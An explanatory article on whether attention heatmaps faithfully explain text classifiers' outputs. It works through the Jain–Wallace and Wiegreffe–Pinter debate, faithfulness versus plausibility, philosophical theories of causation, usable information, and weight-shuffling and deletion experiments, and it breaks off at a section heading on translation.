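# Attention That Can Be Altered Without Changing the Output: Does It Still Tell Us How a Model Normally Behaves?

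## Attention weights and their use as explanations

Attention is a component of neural networks that computes a weighted average of vectors, which are lists of numbers. A network that processes text keeps one vector for each word position, and attention combines these into a single vector. Each position has a non-negative weight, and the weights sum to one. Anyone with access to the network can read the weights, and since the mid-2010s researchers have displayed them as heatmaps, with heavily weighted words in darker colour. Many have offered such heatmaps as explanations of why a network produced its output.

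The use of attention weights as explanations came into dispute when Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reported that they could often replace a network's attention weights with very different ones while barely changing the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the existence of a second set of weights does not make the first explanation false. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) listed 28 works in the debate. The overview *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still describes the difference between attention as a mechanism and attention as an explanation as an open research question.

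### A small classifier with attention

Attention began in machine translation. Earlier translation networks encoded the whole source sentence as a single fixed-length vector, and their translations got worse as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, let the network keep one vector per source word and compute a new weighted average of them for each word of the translation. Researchers then adapted a simpler form of attention for text classifiers, with one weighted average for the whole text, and most early experiments on attention as explanation used such classifiers.

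Jain and Wallace's version works as follows. The network first converts each word into a vector. A recurrent network, which moves through a text one position at a time and updates a running state as it goes, then passes over these vectors twice, once from left to right and once from right to left. (Theirs was mainly an LSTM, short for long short-term memory, a common recurrent design.) Joining the two running states at position $t$ gives the hidden state $h_t$. A small learned function assigns each hidden state a score $e_t$, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

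$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

Suppose the three words "what a waste" receive the scores 0, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 1 and about 2.72, so the weights come out at roughly 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. The network then averages the hidden states with these weights and computes its output:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is another set of learned numbers, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability, such as the probability that a film review is positive. If the task involves a second text, such as a question about a passage, the scores also depend on a vector that represents that second text.

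Training adjusts all of these parts together, based only on whether the final output is correct. The training data doesn't include correct attention weights, and nothing in the procedure pushes the network towards weights that a human reader would find sensible.

### Hidden states and words

A heatmap shows the weight $\alpha_t$ over the word at position $t$, but the network multiplies that weight by the hidden state $h_t$. Bahdanau and colleagues chose a bidirectional network so that each word's vector would summarise the words before and after it, with an emphasis on near neighbours. In the phrase "what a waste of time", the hidden state at "time" may well encode that "waste" came two words earlier, and a large weight on "time" would then feed information about "waste" into the average. Jain and Wallace suspect that much of the trouble with heatmaps arises because the network computes its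 weights from hidden states that every word in the text can influence, while researchers display those weights over the original words. For contrast, they also built a classifier without recurrence, in which $h_t$ depends only on the word at position $t$, so a weight on that position is a weight on that word.

Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, widen the gap. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrent network and let each position compute its own weighted average over the positions in the text. Every layer of a transformer does this many times in parallel, once in each attention head, and passes the results to the next layer, which therefore averages over vectors that are already blends. The original transformer had eight heads per attention layer and six layers in each of its two halves. Llama-3.1-70B has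 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 heads in total, according to the specifications in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). Each head has its own set of weights for every position, so the model has no single attention heatmap. In some recent models, many layers do not keep a separate entry for each past word. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 93 layers, and 69 of them use a form of linear attention, according to its model card. Linear attention folds the preceding text into a running state, from which the network can no longer directly retrieve individual past words, as Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*. Kimi K3's other 24 layers attend over the whole preceding text. In its successor, K3.1 Pro, those layers attend to at most 2,048 selected positions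 at a time, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated how much of a word remains in the hidden state at its position in BERT, an early transformer with twelve layers. They measured how strongly a small change to each input word's vector would change a given hidden state, and expressed the effects as shares of the total. The median share of the position's own word was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other word had a larger share than the position's own word in 30% of cases. However, a simple linear map trained to recover the original word from the last layer's hidden state picked the right word out of the sentence 93% of the time. There is therefore some basis for labelling a hidden state with its word, but a chart of how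 much one word attends to another leaves out most of what the attention is averaging. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, considered raw attention weights unreliable as explanations for this reason, and proposed two ways of tracing attention back through the layers to the input words. Both agreed better than the raw weights did with other measures of each word's importance.

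### How heatmaps came to count as reasons

Researchers have treated attention weights as explanations since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues printed grids of the weights from their English-to-French translator and wrote that these showed which source positions "were considered more important" for each French word. The grids were persuasive because the weights could match a bilingual reader's choices. For example, when the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it skipped two words to put its weight for "zone" on "Area". Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a side benefit of the transformer and observed that many heads seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence.

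Readers can check a translation model's attention weights by looking up which English word corresponds to a French one. They can't check a classifier's weights this way, because a label such as "negative" doesn't correspond to any one word in a long review. Researchers still used attention heatmaps for classifiers. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) traces how they came to present highlighted words as a picture of a network's "reasoning process" while it remained unclear what made a word important. Some of this work concerned medical records, where a doctor might act on the highlighted words.

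Jain and Wallace open with a film review whose writer wonders, fifteen minutes in, whether to leave the theatre or go to sleep, and ends by calling the film a waste of time. The classifier gives the review a score of 0.01, meaning it is almost certainly negative, and the attention heatmap highlights "waste". Most people would conclude that "waste" is largely responsible for the score. Jain and Wallace then put different attention weights into the same network, emphasizing "was" instead, and the score was still 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for it.

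The heatmap accurately shows that the hidden state at "waste" received the largest weight, because the weights it displays are part of the computation. It is easy to conclude from this that the word "waste" caused the verdict, but the heatmap alone cannot settle that. The answer also depends on what that hidden state contained and what the rest of the network did with the average.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

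In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish between two existing terms that were often used loosely. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a program trained on human-written explanations to justify a model's decisions may produce fluent, convincing text, but nothing guarantees that the text has any connection with the computation behind those decisions.

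It is dangerous to mistake an explanation's plausibility for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because the judge acts on it. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. In another of their thought experiments, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. These heatmaps would help people make better decisions, since a sensible-looking one would signal a correct answer, even though the highlighted words had played no special part in the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures only plausibility. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation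 was faithful, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

On this view, a heatmap is a claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the decision than others. Researchers can test this claim, for example by deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the decision changes. It needs testing even though the weights come from inside the model. Some researchers had called attention "inherently interpretable", and Jacovi and Goldberg reply that this claim also needs evidence.

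Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves out part of the computation, so a critic can always find inputs on which the explanation and the model diverge. They call a perfectly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. A method might work well for film reviews and badly for answering questions. They give no formula for these degrees and leave that as a challenge to the field, but "faithful enough" means little without a scale. One swapped attention heatmap is a counterexample that can refute the claim that attention is always strictly faithful, but it doesn't show how faithful attention usually is.

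### Two distances and eight datasets

To say that a heatmap changed a great deal while the output hardly changed, one needs a measure for each. Jain and Wallace used total variation distance (TVD) for outputs, and Wiegreffe and Pinter followed them. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of output probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$$

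With two classes, the total variation distance (TVD) is the change in the probability of either class. If a review's probability of being positive moves from 0.01 to 0.03, the TVD is 0.02.

For attention weights both pairs of researchers used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each of two distributions with their average $\bar{\alpha}$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}[\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}[\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}]$$

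KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_t p_t \ln(p_t/q_t)$, which grows as $p$ puts weight where $q$ has little. The JSD of two heatmaps ranges from zero, when they are identical, to $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), when they have no highlighted word in common. This maximum doesn't depend on the length of the text. If each heatmap puts half its weight on a word they share and the other half on a word of its own, the JSD is half the maximum, about 0.35.

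JSD does not depend on which words the weight moves between. Moving all the weight from "waste" to its neighbour "of" gives the same 0.69 as moving it to the far end of the review, although neighbouring hidden states may hold much the same information. A high JSD therefore establishes that two heatmaps look different to a reader, but not that the network has drawn on different information.

The early experiments reuse the same few collections of English text. IMDb contains film reviews, averaging about 180 words, which the classifier labels as positive or negative. SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, is used for the same task with single sentences of about 19 words. In AG News, the classifier separates world news from business news. In 20 Newsgroups, it separates posts about baseball from posts about hockey, after training on only about 1,400 posts. Diabetes contains hospital discharge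 summaries, averaging nearly 1,900 words, from which the classifier predicts whether the patient has a diagnosis of diabetes. Anemia draws on the same database of hospital records, and the classifier predicts whether a patient's anemia is acute or chronic. SNLI contains 570,000 pairs of sentences, and the network must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. bAbI contains very short stories with a vocabulary of about 40 words, followed by questions such as "Where is Sandra?", whose answers depend on one, two or three sentences of the story.

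Jain and Wallace chose an IMDb review that the model scores 0.01 under both the original attention weights and a very different set. If a researcher can replace the attention heatmap this much without changing the output, it is unclear what the original heatmap showed about the network.

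## How something can be unnecessary and still informative

### The argument from alternatives

Jain and Wallace draw a general conclusion from swapped heatmaps like the one for the film review. In numbered steps, their argument runs:

1. A faithful explanation of an output must change when the output changes, and only then.
2. For many predictions, a very different attention pattern would have given the same output.
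3. So the attention pattern can change while the output stays the same.
4. Therefore the attention pattern is not a faithful explanation of the output.

Step 2 can be tested, and experiments on trained classifiers have found such alternatives for many texts. Most of the disagreement is about step 1, which is a claim about what explanations are.

Jain and Wallace expect a different attention pattern to produce a different prediction, and where it doesn't, they count the two patterns as equally plausible explanations. They don't claim the converse, that a different prediction requires a different pattern, and their argument doesn't need it. Attention weights wouldn't meet that requirement anyway, because they are never negative and so can't show which way a word pushes the prediction. A network can put 0.6 on "brilliant" in one review and 0.6 on "dreadful" at the same position in another, and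 reach opposite predictions with identical weights.

Bibal and colleagues report that Jacovi and Goldberg link the argument to what they call the prediction assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. This rules out a network reaching the same output in two different ways. But when a researcher moves the weight from "waste" to "was", the network averages different hidden states, so faithful explanations of the original and altered computations ought to differ, even if both computations output 0.01. Step 1 ties the explanation to the output alone, although faithfulness concerns how the model reached that output.

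Wiegreffe and Pinter reject the step on similar grounds. In their view, attention scores provide "an explanation; not the explanation". They also find it unsurprising that a classifier with two labels has alternative sets of attention weights. Its output depends on a single number, which the network computes using 179 weights for an average IMDb review. The weights must sum to one and produce the same number as before. These two constraints leave 177 independent directions in which a researcher can move the weights without changing the output, as long as no weight becomes negative.

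An explanation is *exclusive* if no substantially different one fits the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that whether explanations must be exclusive depends on what people want from them. A plausible rationale doesn't have to be exclusive. But they accept that exclusivity is a well-defined requirement for the stronger claim that attention explains how the model gets from inputs to outputs. If a model can make the same prediction with many diverse sets of attention weights, studying its attention does not reveal how its inputs and outputs are related.

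Jain and Wallace anticipated the objection. They grant that one prediction may have several plausible explanations, but maintain that the model should then "highlight all plausible explanations". They also allow that someone might settle for one sufficient explanation, which they consider acceptable in some situations but a problem in others. Suppose that two notes in a patient's file each mention diabetes, and the heatmap highlights only one. If the doctor discovers that the highlighted note belongs to another patient, she needs to know about the second note, because it may support the same prediction by itself. But an engineer who wants to know which note the classifier used could not find out from a heatmap that highlighted both.

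The engineer's question remains after the rest of the dispute has ended. In their joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) reviewed the exchange, including a blog post in which Jain had replied to his critics. In that post, Jain accepts that multiple valid causes can exist, then asks whether attention shows which one the model used.

### Two short reviews

A constructed example helps here. The formula for the small classifier's output can be rearranged like this:

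$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

The position score $s_t$ measures how much the hidden state at position $t$ raises or lowers the output per unit of attention weight. It is separate from the attention score $e_t$, which determines that weight. For simplicity, we assume each hidden state reflects only the word at its own position.

Suppose the network gives the weights (0.6, 0, 0.1, 0.3) to the words of two film reviews, "brilliant cast, slow start" and "brilliant, superb, slow start". The softmax function never produces a weight of exactly zero, but it can produce one close enough to zero to make no difference. The table lists what each word contributes to the total, first with these weights and then after a researcher swaps the weights of the first two words.

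| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Brilliant cast, slow start": position scores | 4 | 1 | −2 | 1 | | |
| Supplied with the original weights | 2.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.924 |
| Supplied after the swap | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.668 |
| "Brilliant, superb, slow start": position scores | 4 | 4 | −2 | 1 | | |
| Supplied with the original weights | 2.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.924 |
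| Supplied after the swap | 0 | 2.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.924 |

In both reviews, the network did the same arithmetic with "brilliant", which supplied 2.4 of the 2.5. The swap changes both heatmaps by the same amount, a JSD of 0.42. It lowers the output for "brilliant cast" from 0.924 to 0.668 but leaves the output for "brilliant, superb" unchanged. By the argument from alternatives, attention therefore fails to explain the output for "brilliant, superb". But the only difference between the reviews is that "superb" could have supplied the same amount as "brilliant", although it had no weight and supplied nothing.

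The example involves three properties that the debate often treats as one. An attention pattern is *necessary* for an output if changing the pattern would have changed the output. A position is *causally used* if its hidden state contributed to the output through its attention weight. Attention is *informative* if seeing it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour.

Whether a pattern of weights is necessary depends on which alternatives one allows. Even for "brilliant cast", the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) give a total of exactly 2.5, although the heatmap differs from the original by a JSD of 0.31, so the exact pattern was unnecessary. But only the first position has a score above 1, which means that any weights that give 2.5 must put at least half on "brilliant". For "brilliant, superb", the weight on "brilliant" can fall to zero. A researcher who finds an alternative heatmap should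 therefore also check what all the alternatives have in common, which the distance between two heatmaps doesn't show.

Whether a pattern is necessary also depends on how finely we describe the output. If the classifier labels a review positive whenever the output exceeds 0.5, both reviews stay positive after the swap. The original pattern was then unnecessary for both labels, though it was necessary for one review's probability of 0.924.

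The weights alone don't establish causal use. Suppose another review has the same weights but position scores of (0, 1, −2, 9). The total and output are again 2.5 and 0.924. But the word with a weight of 0.6 now contributes nothing, while the last word, with half that weight, contributes 2.7. A heatmap of this review would be identical to the other two and would draw the reader's eye to a word that made no contribution. Answering the question in Jain's reply requires both the weight and the position score. In a network whose hidden states mix several words, one also needs to know what the hidden state contains.

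### Causes with a substitute

Philosophers have long discussed causes that were unnecessary for their effects. In 1973, David Lewis proposed analysing causation through counterfactual dependence, where one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) recounts that Lewis recognised an event can have a cause it does not depend on. For example, two assassins might aim at a dictator, and one holds his fire when he sees the other pull the trigger. Her shot kills the dictator, but he would have died without it because the other assassin would have fired. This is a case of *pre-emption*, in which one cause produces the effect before a substitute can.

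Lewis handled the assassins by following the process step by step. Once the bullet is in the air, the second assassin has already given up, so at that point the death depends on the bullet. But this approach fails in philosopher Ned Hall's example, where Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle had stood. The shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's rock at any point of its flight, because Billy's is right behind it. Still, Suzy broke the bottle, so it is a mistake to infer from "it would have broken anyway" that her throw wasn't the cause. The argument from alternatives has the same flaw if the swap is taken to show that the network didn't use "brilliant".

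Lewis tried two further repairs, and both work for the reviews. One was to compare the case with another without the substitute. If Suzy throws in exactly the same way and Billy isn't there, the shattering does depend on her throw. The process from her hand to the bottle is the same in both cases, so Lewis counted her throw as a cause in both. The same comparison applies to the two reviews. "Brilliant" contributes 0.6 times 4 in each, but only "brilliant, superb" contains a second word that could replace it. If "brilliant" is a cause of the output in "brilliant cast", it is also a cause in "brilliant, superb".

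His later proposal, from 2000, was to check whether small changes in the supposed cause would change the effect. If Suzy's rock had been lighter, or if she had thrown it sooner, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference. In "brilliant, superb", raising the position score of "brilliant" from 4 to 5 raises the output from 0.924 to 0.957, while raising that of "superb" does nothing, because its weight is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the objection that this test finds too many causes. Rain in December that delays a forest fire from January to February influences the fire, but few people would call the rain its cause. The test has the same weakness here, because "slow" influences the output by pushing it down, but nobody would give it as the reason for a positive verdict.

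J. L. Mackie had offered a different account in the 1960s. On his account, a cause is an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. For example, a short circuit, flammable material and oxygen are together sufficient for a house fire. The short circuit is not sufficient alone, but the combination would not be sufficient without it, even though an arsonist could have started a fire another way. In "brilliant, superb", the weight of 0.6 on "brilliant" is also an INUS condition. Together with the position scores and the other weights, it is sufficient for the output of 0.924. This combination is not sufficient without it, although a different combination, with the weight on "superb", would also have been sufficient.

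The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define actual causation using equations that describe how each variable depends on others, which is now the dominant approach. Roughly, their definition allows some facts to be held as they actually were while the supposed cause is removed. Billy's rock never touched the bottle. Holding that fixed and removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle whole, so her throw was a cause. In the review, holding the weight on "superb" at zero and removing the weight on "brilliant" leaves the other two words, which contribute a total of 0.1. The output drops to 0.525, so "brilliant" counts as a cause. The remaining weights sum to only 0.4, which the softmax function could never produce, but scaling them up to sum to one gives a similar output, 0.562.

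On all these accounts, something can be a cause without being necessary, and the same holds for attention. But the alternative attention pattern in the example network differs from Billy's rock, which he had already thrown and which would have broken the bottle without further help. Nothing in the network would have moved 0.6 of the weight to "superb". If a researcher removes "brilliant" and the remaining weights keep their proportions, as they do under softmax when the attention scores stay the same, the output falls to 0.562. It stays at 0.924 only if the researcher puts the weight on "superb" by hand.

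A network can have a real backup, which makes the comparison with Billy closer. In a recurrent classifier, deleting a word also changes the hidden states at other positions, and with them the attention scores. The network might then attend to "superb" on its own. To find out, a researcher has to delete the word and let the network recompute everything. Overwriting the attention weights shows which outputs the rest of the network could produce, but little about where its attention would have gone.

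In another respect, the comparison makes attention look more informative than it is. We know that Suzy's rock hit the bottle because we can follow it all the way there, but a large attention weight shows only part of the route to the output, as in the review with the scores (0, 1, −2, 9).

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) apply the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation to this debate in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*. On that account, a causal explanation must show what would have happened if the factors it cites had been different. To find that out, researchers need *surgical* interventions, which change one variable while holding the other relevant ones fixed. Grimsley and colleagues accept that an alternative attention pattern need not be wrong, because it and the original might both have a real causal connection with the output. But they conclude that attention weights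 alone can never causally explain a model's behaviour, because attention depends on the layers before it and no one can intervene on it surgically.

This goes too far for the small classifier. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights and kept the hidden states fixed, which does isolate the weights' effect on the output, but only as a group, since the weights must sum to one and no single weight can change alone. Grimsley and colleagues have a stronger case about words. A word affects the output through several hidden states as well as the weights, so an experiment that changes only the weights cannot show what the word did.

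### What an observer gains from seeing attention

Whether attention is informative depends on what an observer wants to predict and what they already know. Let $B$ be some behaviour of the model, such as whether its output would fall if someone removed a certain word. Let $Z$ be what the observer already knows, such as the text and the output, and let $A$ be the attention weights. Attention is informative to the extent that adding $A$ to $Z$ improves the observer's predictions of $B$.

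Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a way to measure such improvements. They represent an observer by a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. Each rule takes in some information and returns probabilities for what will happen. A rule's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what did happen, so a confident mistake costs a great deal. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any available rule achieves:

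$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(B \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[z](b)\big]$$

Xu and colleagues compare an observer who has the information with one who has none. The observers here already have a text in front of them, so the relevant quantity is what attention adds to it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) discusses this conditional version, the information usable beyond what another variable provides. For attention it is:

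$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(A \to B \mid Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(B \mid Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(B \mid Z, A)$$

Suppose an engineer looks at many reviews like "brilliant, superb, slow start", each with two equally strong words, and has to say which word's removal would lower the output. From the text alone she can only give each word a probability of one half, so her log loss is one bit per review. Then she sees the attention heatmaps, and the word with more weight is the right answer in 90% of reviews. If she gives that word a probability of 0.9, her average loss falls to 0.47 bits, so the heatmaps give her 0.53 bits of information per review.

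That is an average. In the 10% of reviews where the heatmap points to the wrong word, she loses 3.32 bits and would have done better with her coin toss. A heatmap that is informative on average can therefore mislead its reader about a particular text. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) makes the general point that information can have negative value in a single case, even though usable information as a whole cannot be negative.

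The definition has to mention an observer because the text and the network together determine the attention weights. Anyone with both and enough computing power can work out the weights, the output, and the output after any deletion, so they gain nothing from seeing attention. Claude Shannon's classical theory of information places no limit on what observers can compute, so in that theory the gain is zero for everyone who has the text and the network. Every heatmap would then be uninformative, as would every other explanation computed from the model.

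Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message in code. By Shannon's measure, the encrypted message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted one, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But a person who can't break the code learns almost nothing from the encrypted message and a great deal from the decrypted one. Classical information theory has a theorem that processing data cannot increase the information in it. Processing can increase usable information, however, by putting information into a form that the observer can use. A heatmap might do this for a person who has a review in front of them and cannot run a recurrent network in their head, but it would add nothing for an engineer who can delete each word and rerun the network.

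The formula uses the best rule in $\mathcal{V}$, so it measures what an observer could gain after learning how to read the weights, and a beginner may gain less. Xu and colleagues also require that an observer can always ignore the extra information, which guarantees that the average gain is never negative. But people may be unable to ignore a heatmap that is convincing and wrong, and believing it may make their predictions worse. Informativeness therefore has to be measured for a particular group of people and a particular task, and cannot be determined from the weights alone.

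In the two reviews, the attention pattern is more informative where it is unnecessary. Take an observer who knows the position scores and the output but not the weights. For "brilliant cast", she can work out that at least half of the weight must be on "brilliant", because nothing else would produce 0.924, so the heatmap adds little. For "brilliant, superb", the output would be the same with the 0.6 on either word. This makes the original pattern unnecessary, but it also means she can't infer the pattern from the output and needs the heatmap to find out which word supplied the 2.4.

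### Four combinations

An attention pattern can be necessary or unnecessary, and informative or uninformative, in any combination. The table gives an example of each combination. In each example, an observer has the text and the output and wants to know which word's removal would change the output.

| | Informative | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | "Brilliant cast, slow start", for a reader who doesn't know the position scores. The swap lowers the output, and the heatmap marks the word that the output depends on. | A constant component. The network puts 0.6 of its weight on the first position of every text, and moving that weight would change the outputs. |
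| Unnecessary | "Brilliant, superb, slow start". The swap changes nothing, and the heatmap shows which of two equally strong words the network drew on. | All four position scores are 2.5. Every possible set of weights gives 0.924, and removing any one word leaves the output unchanged. |

The constant component is like the oxygen in Mackie's fire. The house couldn't have burned without it, but knowing it was there doesn't help an investigator explain why this house burned and the neighbours' didn't. An observer who knows that the network always puts 0.6 on the first position can draw that part of the heatmap before seeing it, so they gain nothing from seeing it in any single case, even though the network may depend on it in every case. Something similar may hold for the many language models that put much of their attention on the first token of a text. Observers learn something about the model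 in general when they first discover this pattern, but not when they see it again.

The argument from alternatives is strongest when all four position scores are equal. Alternatives exist in that case because any choice of weights gives the same output, and the weights carry no information about which word mattered. A recurrent network can come close to this if it spreads its prediction across all the hidden states. Swapping the weights can't distinguish the equal-score case from "brilliant, superb", because the output stays at 0.924 in both. Removing one word at a time can distinguish them, since no removal changes the output when the scores are equal, but removing "brilliant" from "brilliant, superb" lowers it to 0.562.

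A pattern can help people predict a model's behavior without explaining it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights punctuation when the model is wrong, so people could use the highlights to predict errors but not to learn what causes them. Attention weights could likewise correlate with the output without affecting it. Suppose a programmer changes a network so that it still computes the weights but gives every hidden state an equal share in the average. The weights then have no effect on the output, but they still depend on the same hidden states as the output does. They might well be larger at the words that matter most, and an observer could use them to make good predictions.

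In an ordinary classifier the weights take part in the computation, but that doesn't prove this is why they are informative. To find out, a researcher has to measure how well the weights predict the effect of removing a word or hidden state, and then change the weights themselves to see how much of that effect runs through them. The predictions may be enough for someone who only wants to know which words to check in a medical record, but supporting a claim that the network gave its verdict *because* it attended to those words also requires changing the weights.

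## Altering attention inside a trained model

In 2019 three groups of researchers overwrote the attention weights in trained networks and recomputed the output, leaving everything else unchanged, including the hidden states. They wanted to know how often the output would stay the same. When it does, the original pattern of weights wasn't necessary to produce it.

### Shuffled and substituted weights

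Jain and Wallace started with random shuffles. They ran each test text through the network once and stored the hidden states. Then they shuffled the attention weights among the words, recomputed the output and measured its TVD from the original. They repeated the shuffle 100 times per text and recorded the median TVD. A shuffle keeps the same set of weights, so if one word had a weight of 0.8, one of the words still has that weight afterwards.

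For the film review with "what a waste of time", the median change in output was 0.006. Shuffling nearly equal weights has little effect, so Jain and Wallace compared the median change with the largest original weight in each text. They found many texts in which one word had a large weight but shuffling barely changed the output. In a review of 179 words, most shuffles put the largest weight on an unremarkable word. If the output barely changes anyway, the hidden states at unremarkable words must supply much the same evidence as the hidden state that originally had the largest weight.

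Their second experiment replaced chance with a search. For each text they looked for the weights $\alpha'$ that differ most from the original weights $\hat\alpha$ while keeping the output within a small tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\alpha'}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha', \hat\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\alpha'), \hat{y}(\hat\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

These substitute weights are called *adversarial attention*. Jain and Wallace searched for several sets at once, favoring sets that differed from each other as well as from the original. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.01 for text classification. For question answering they used 0.05, because small changes across many possible answers add up to a larger TVD.

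On most datasets, the search found substitute weights with a JSD close to the maximum of 0.69 for a large share of the texts. Distant substitutes were only slightly harder to find when one word had a large weight. In one bAbI story, John and Sandra both travel to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. The substitute weights changed the output by 0.003. Wiegreffe and Pinter observed that the published substitutes for question answering pick a different occurrence of the correct word, so here the weight moved from one "garden" to the other.

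The tolerance of 0.01 also leaves the search a lot of room when the network is confident, as it is on many easy texts. If a review's score is 0.01, any output from 0 to 0.02 passes the test, so the weighted sum of position scores can take any value below about −3.9. For a review with a score of 0.5, the sum can move by only 0.04 in either direction.

The results differed on the Diabetes dataset. When the network predicted that a patient was diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only substitutes that resembled the original. When it predicted that the patient was not diabetic, distant substitutes were easy to find. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words indicate diabetes almost with certainty, and that the prediction drops if the network doesn't attend to them. A negative prediction rests on the absence of such words, which isn't located at any particular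 position. They call the positive cases an exception to the rule, and these are a minority, about 320 of the 1,600 test summaries. But they are also the cases where a doctor would most want to look at the heatmap. Wiegreffe and Pinter add another exception, a question-answering task on CNN news articles, where random shuffles changed the output considerably.

### Removing weights until the label changes

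Working independently, Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, deleted weights instead of moving them. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the network still chose the same label. Their tasks had more labels than most of Jain and Wallace's: ten topics for Yahoo Answers questions, and five or ten possible star ratings for Amazon, Yelp and IMDb reviews. Some of their networks averaged over all the words of a text. Other, hierarchical networks averaged the words of each sentence into a sentence vector and then averaged the sentence vectors. In the hierarchical networks, Serrano and Smith altered only the weights in the final average over sentences.

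They first deleted only the largest weight. In the hierarchical networks with recurrent encoders, this left the label unchanged in roughly 86 to 91% of texts, depending on the dataset, which is a high share given that a typical text had between four and sixteen sentences. The largest weight still mattered more than others. In about 8 to 12% of texts, deleting it changed the label but deleting a randomly chosen weight didn't, while the reverse happened in under 3%.

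Serrano and Smith then deleted weights in order, from the largest down, and counted how many they had to delete before the label flipped. If attention ranks the positions by importance, the label should flip early. Checking every subset to find the smallest one that flips the label would take too long, so they compared attention with other orderings. One of these ranked positions by gradient, meaning how strongly a tiny change in each weight would affect the network's confidence in its chosen label. Attention needed fewer deletions than a random order, but in 10 of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer than attention in more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer deletions than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

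Labels often flipped late under any ordering. For several combinations of network, dataset and ordering, at least half of the texts kept their label until nearly all the weights had been deleted. This alone doesn't count against attention. If every sentence of a question is about ice hockey, deleting the most heavily weighted one leaves the others to support the label "sports". The comparison with gradients is stronger evidence against attention, because it shows that deleting a smaller set of items could flip the label and that the attention weights didn't identify that set. Attention did better at identifying a single decisive item. In 14 of 24 networks, deleting the first item in the attention order flipped the label more often than deleting the first item in the gradient order.

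The encoder strongly affected what share of the attention weights Serrano and Smith had to delete before the model's decision flipped. The share was very large in networks where a hidden state could draw on the entire text, much smaller with an encoder that combines each word only with its near neighbours, and smaller still without any encoder. In the Amazon network that averaged plain word vectors, at most 12.4% of texts needed more than half of their weights deleted, whichever deletion order they used.

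### The same question in translation

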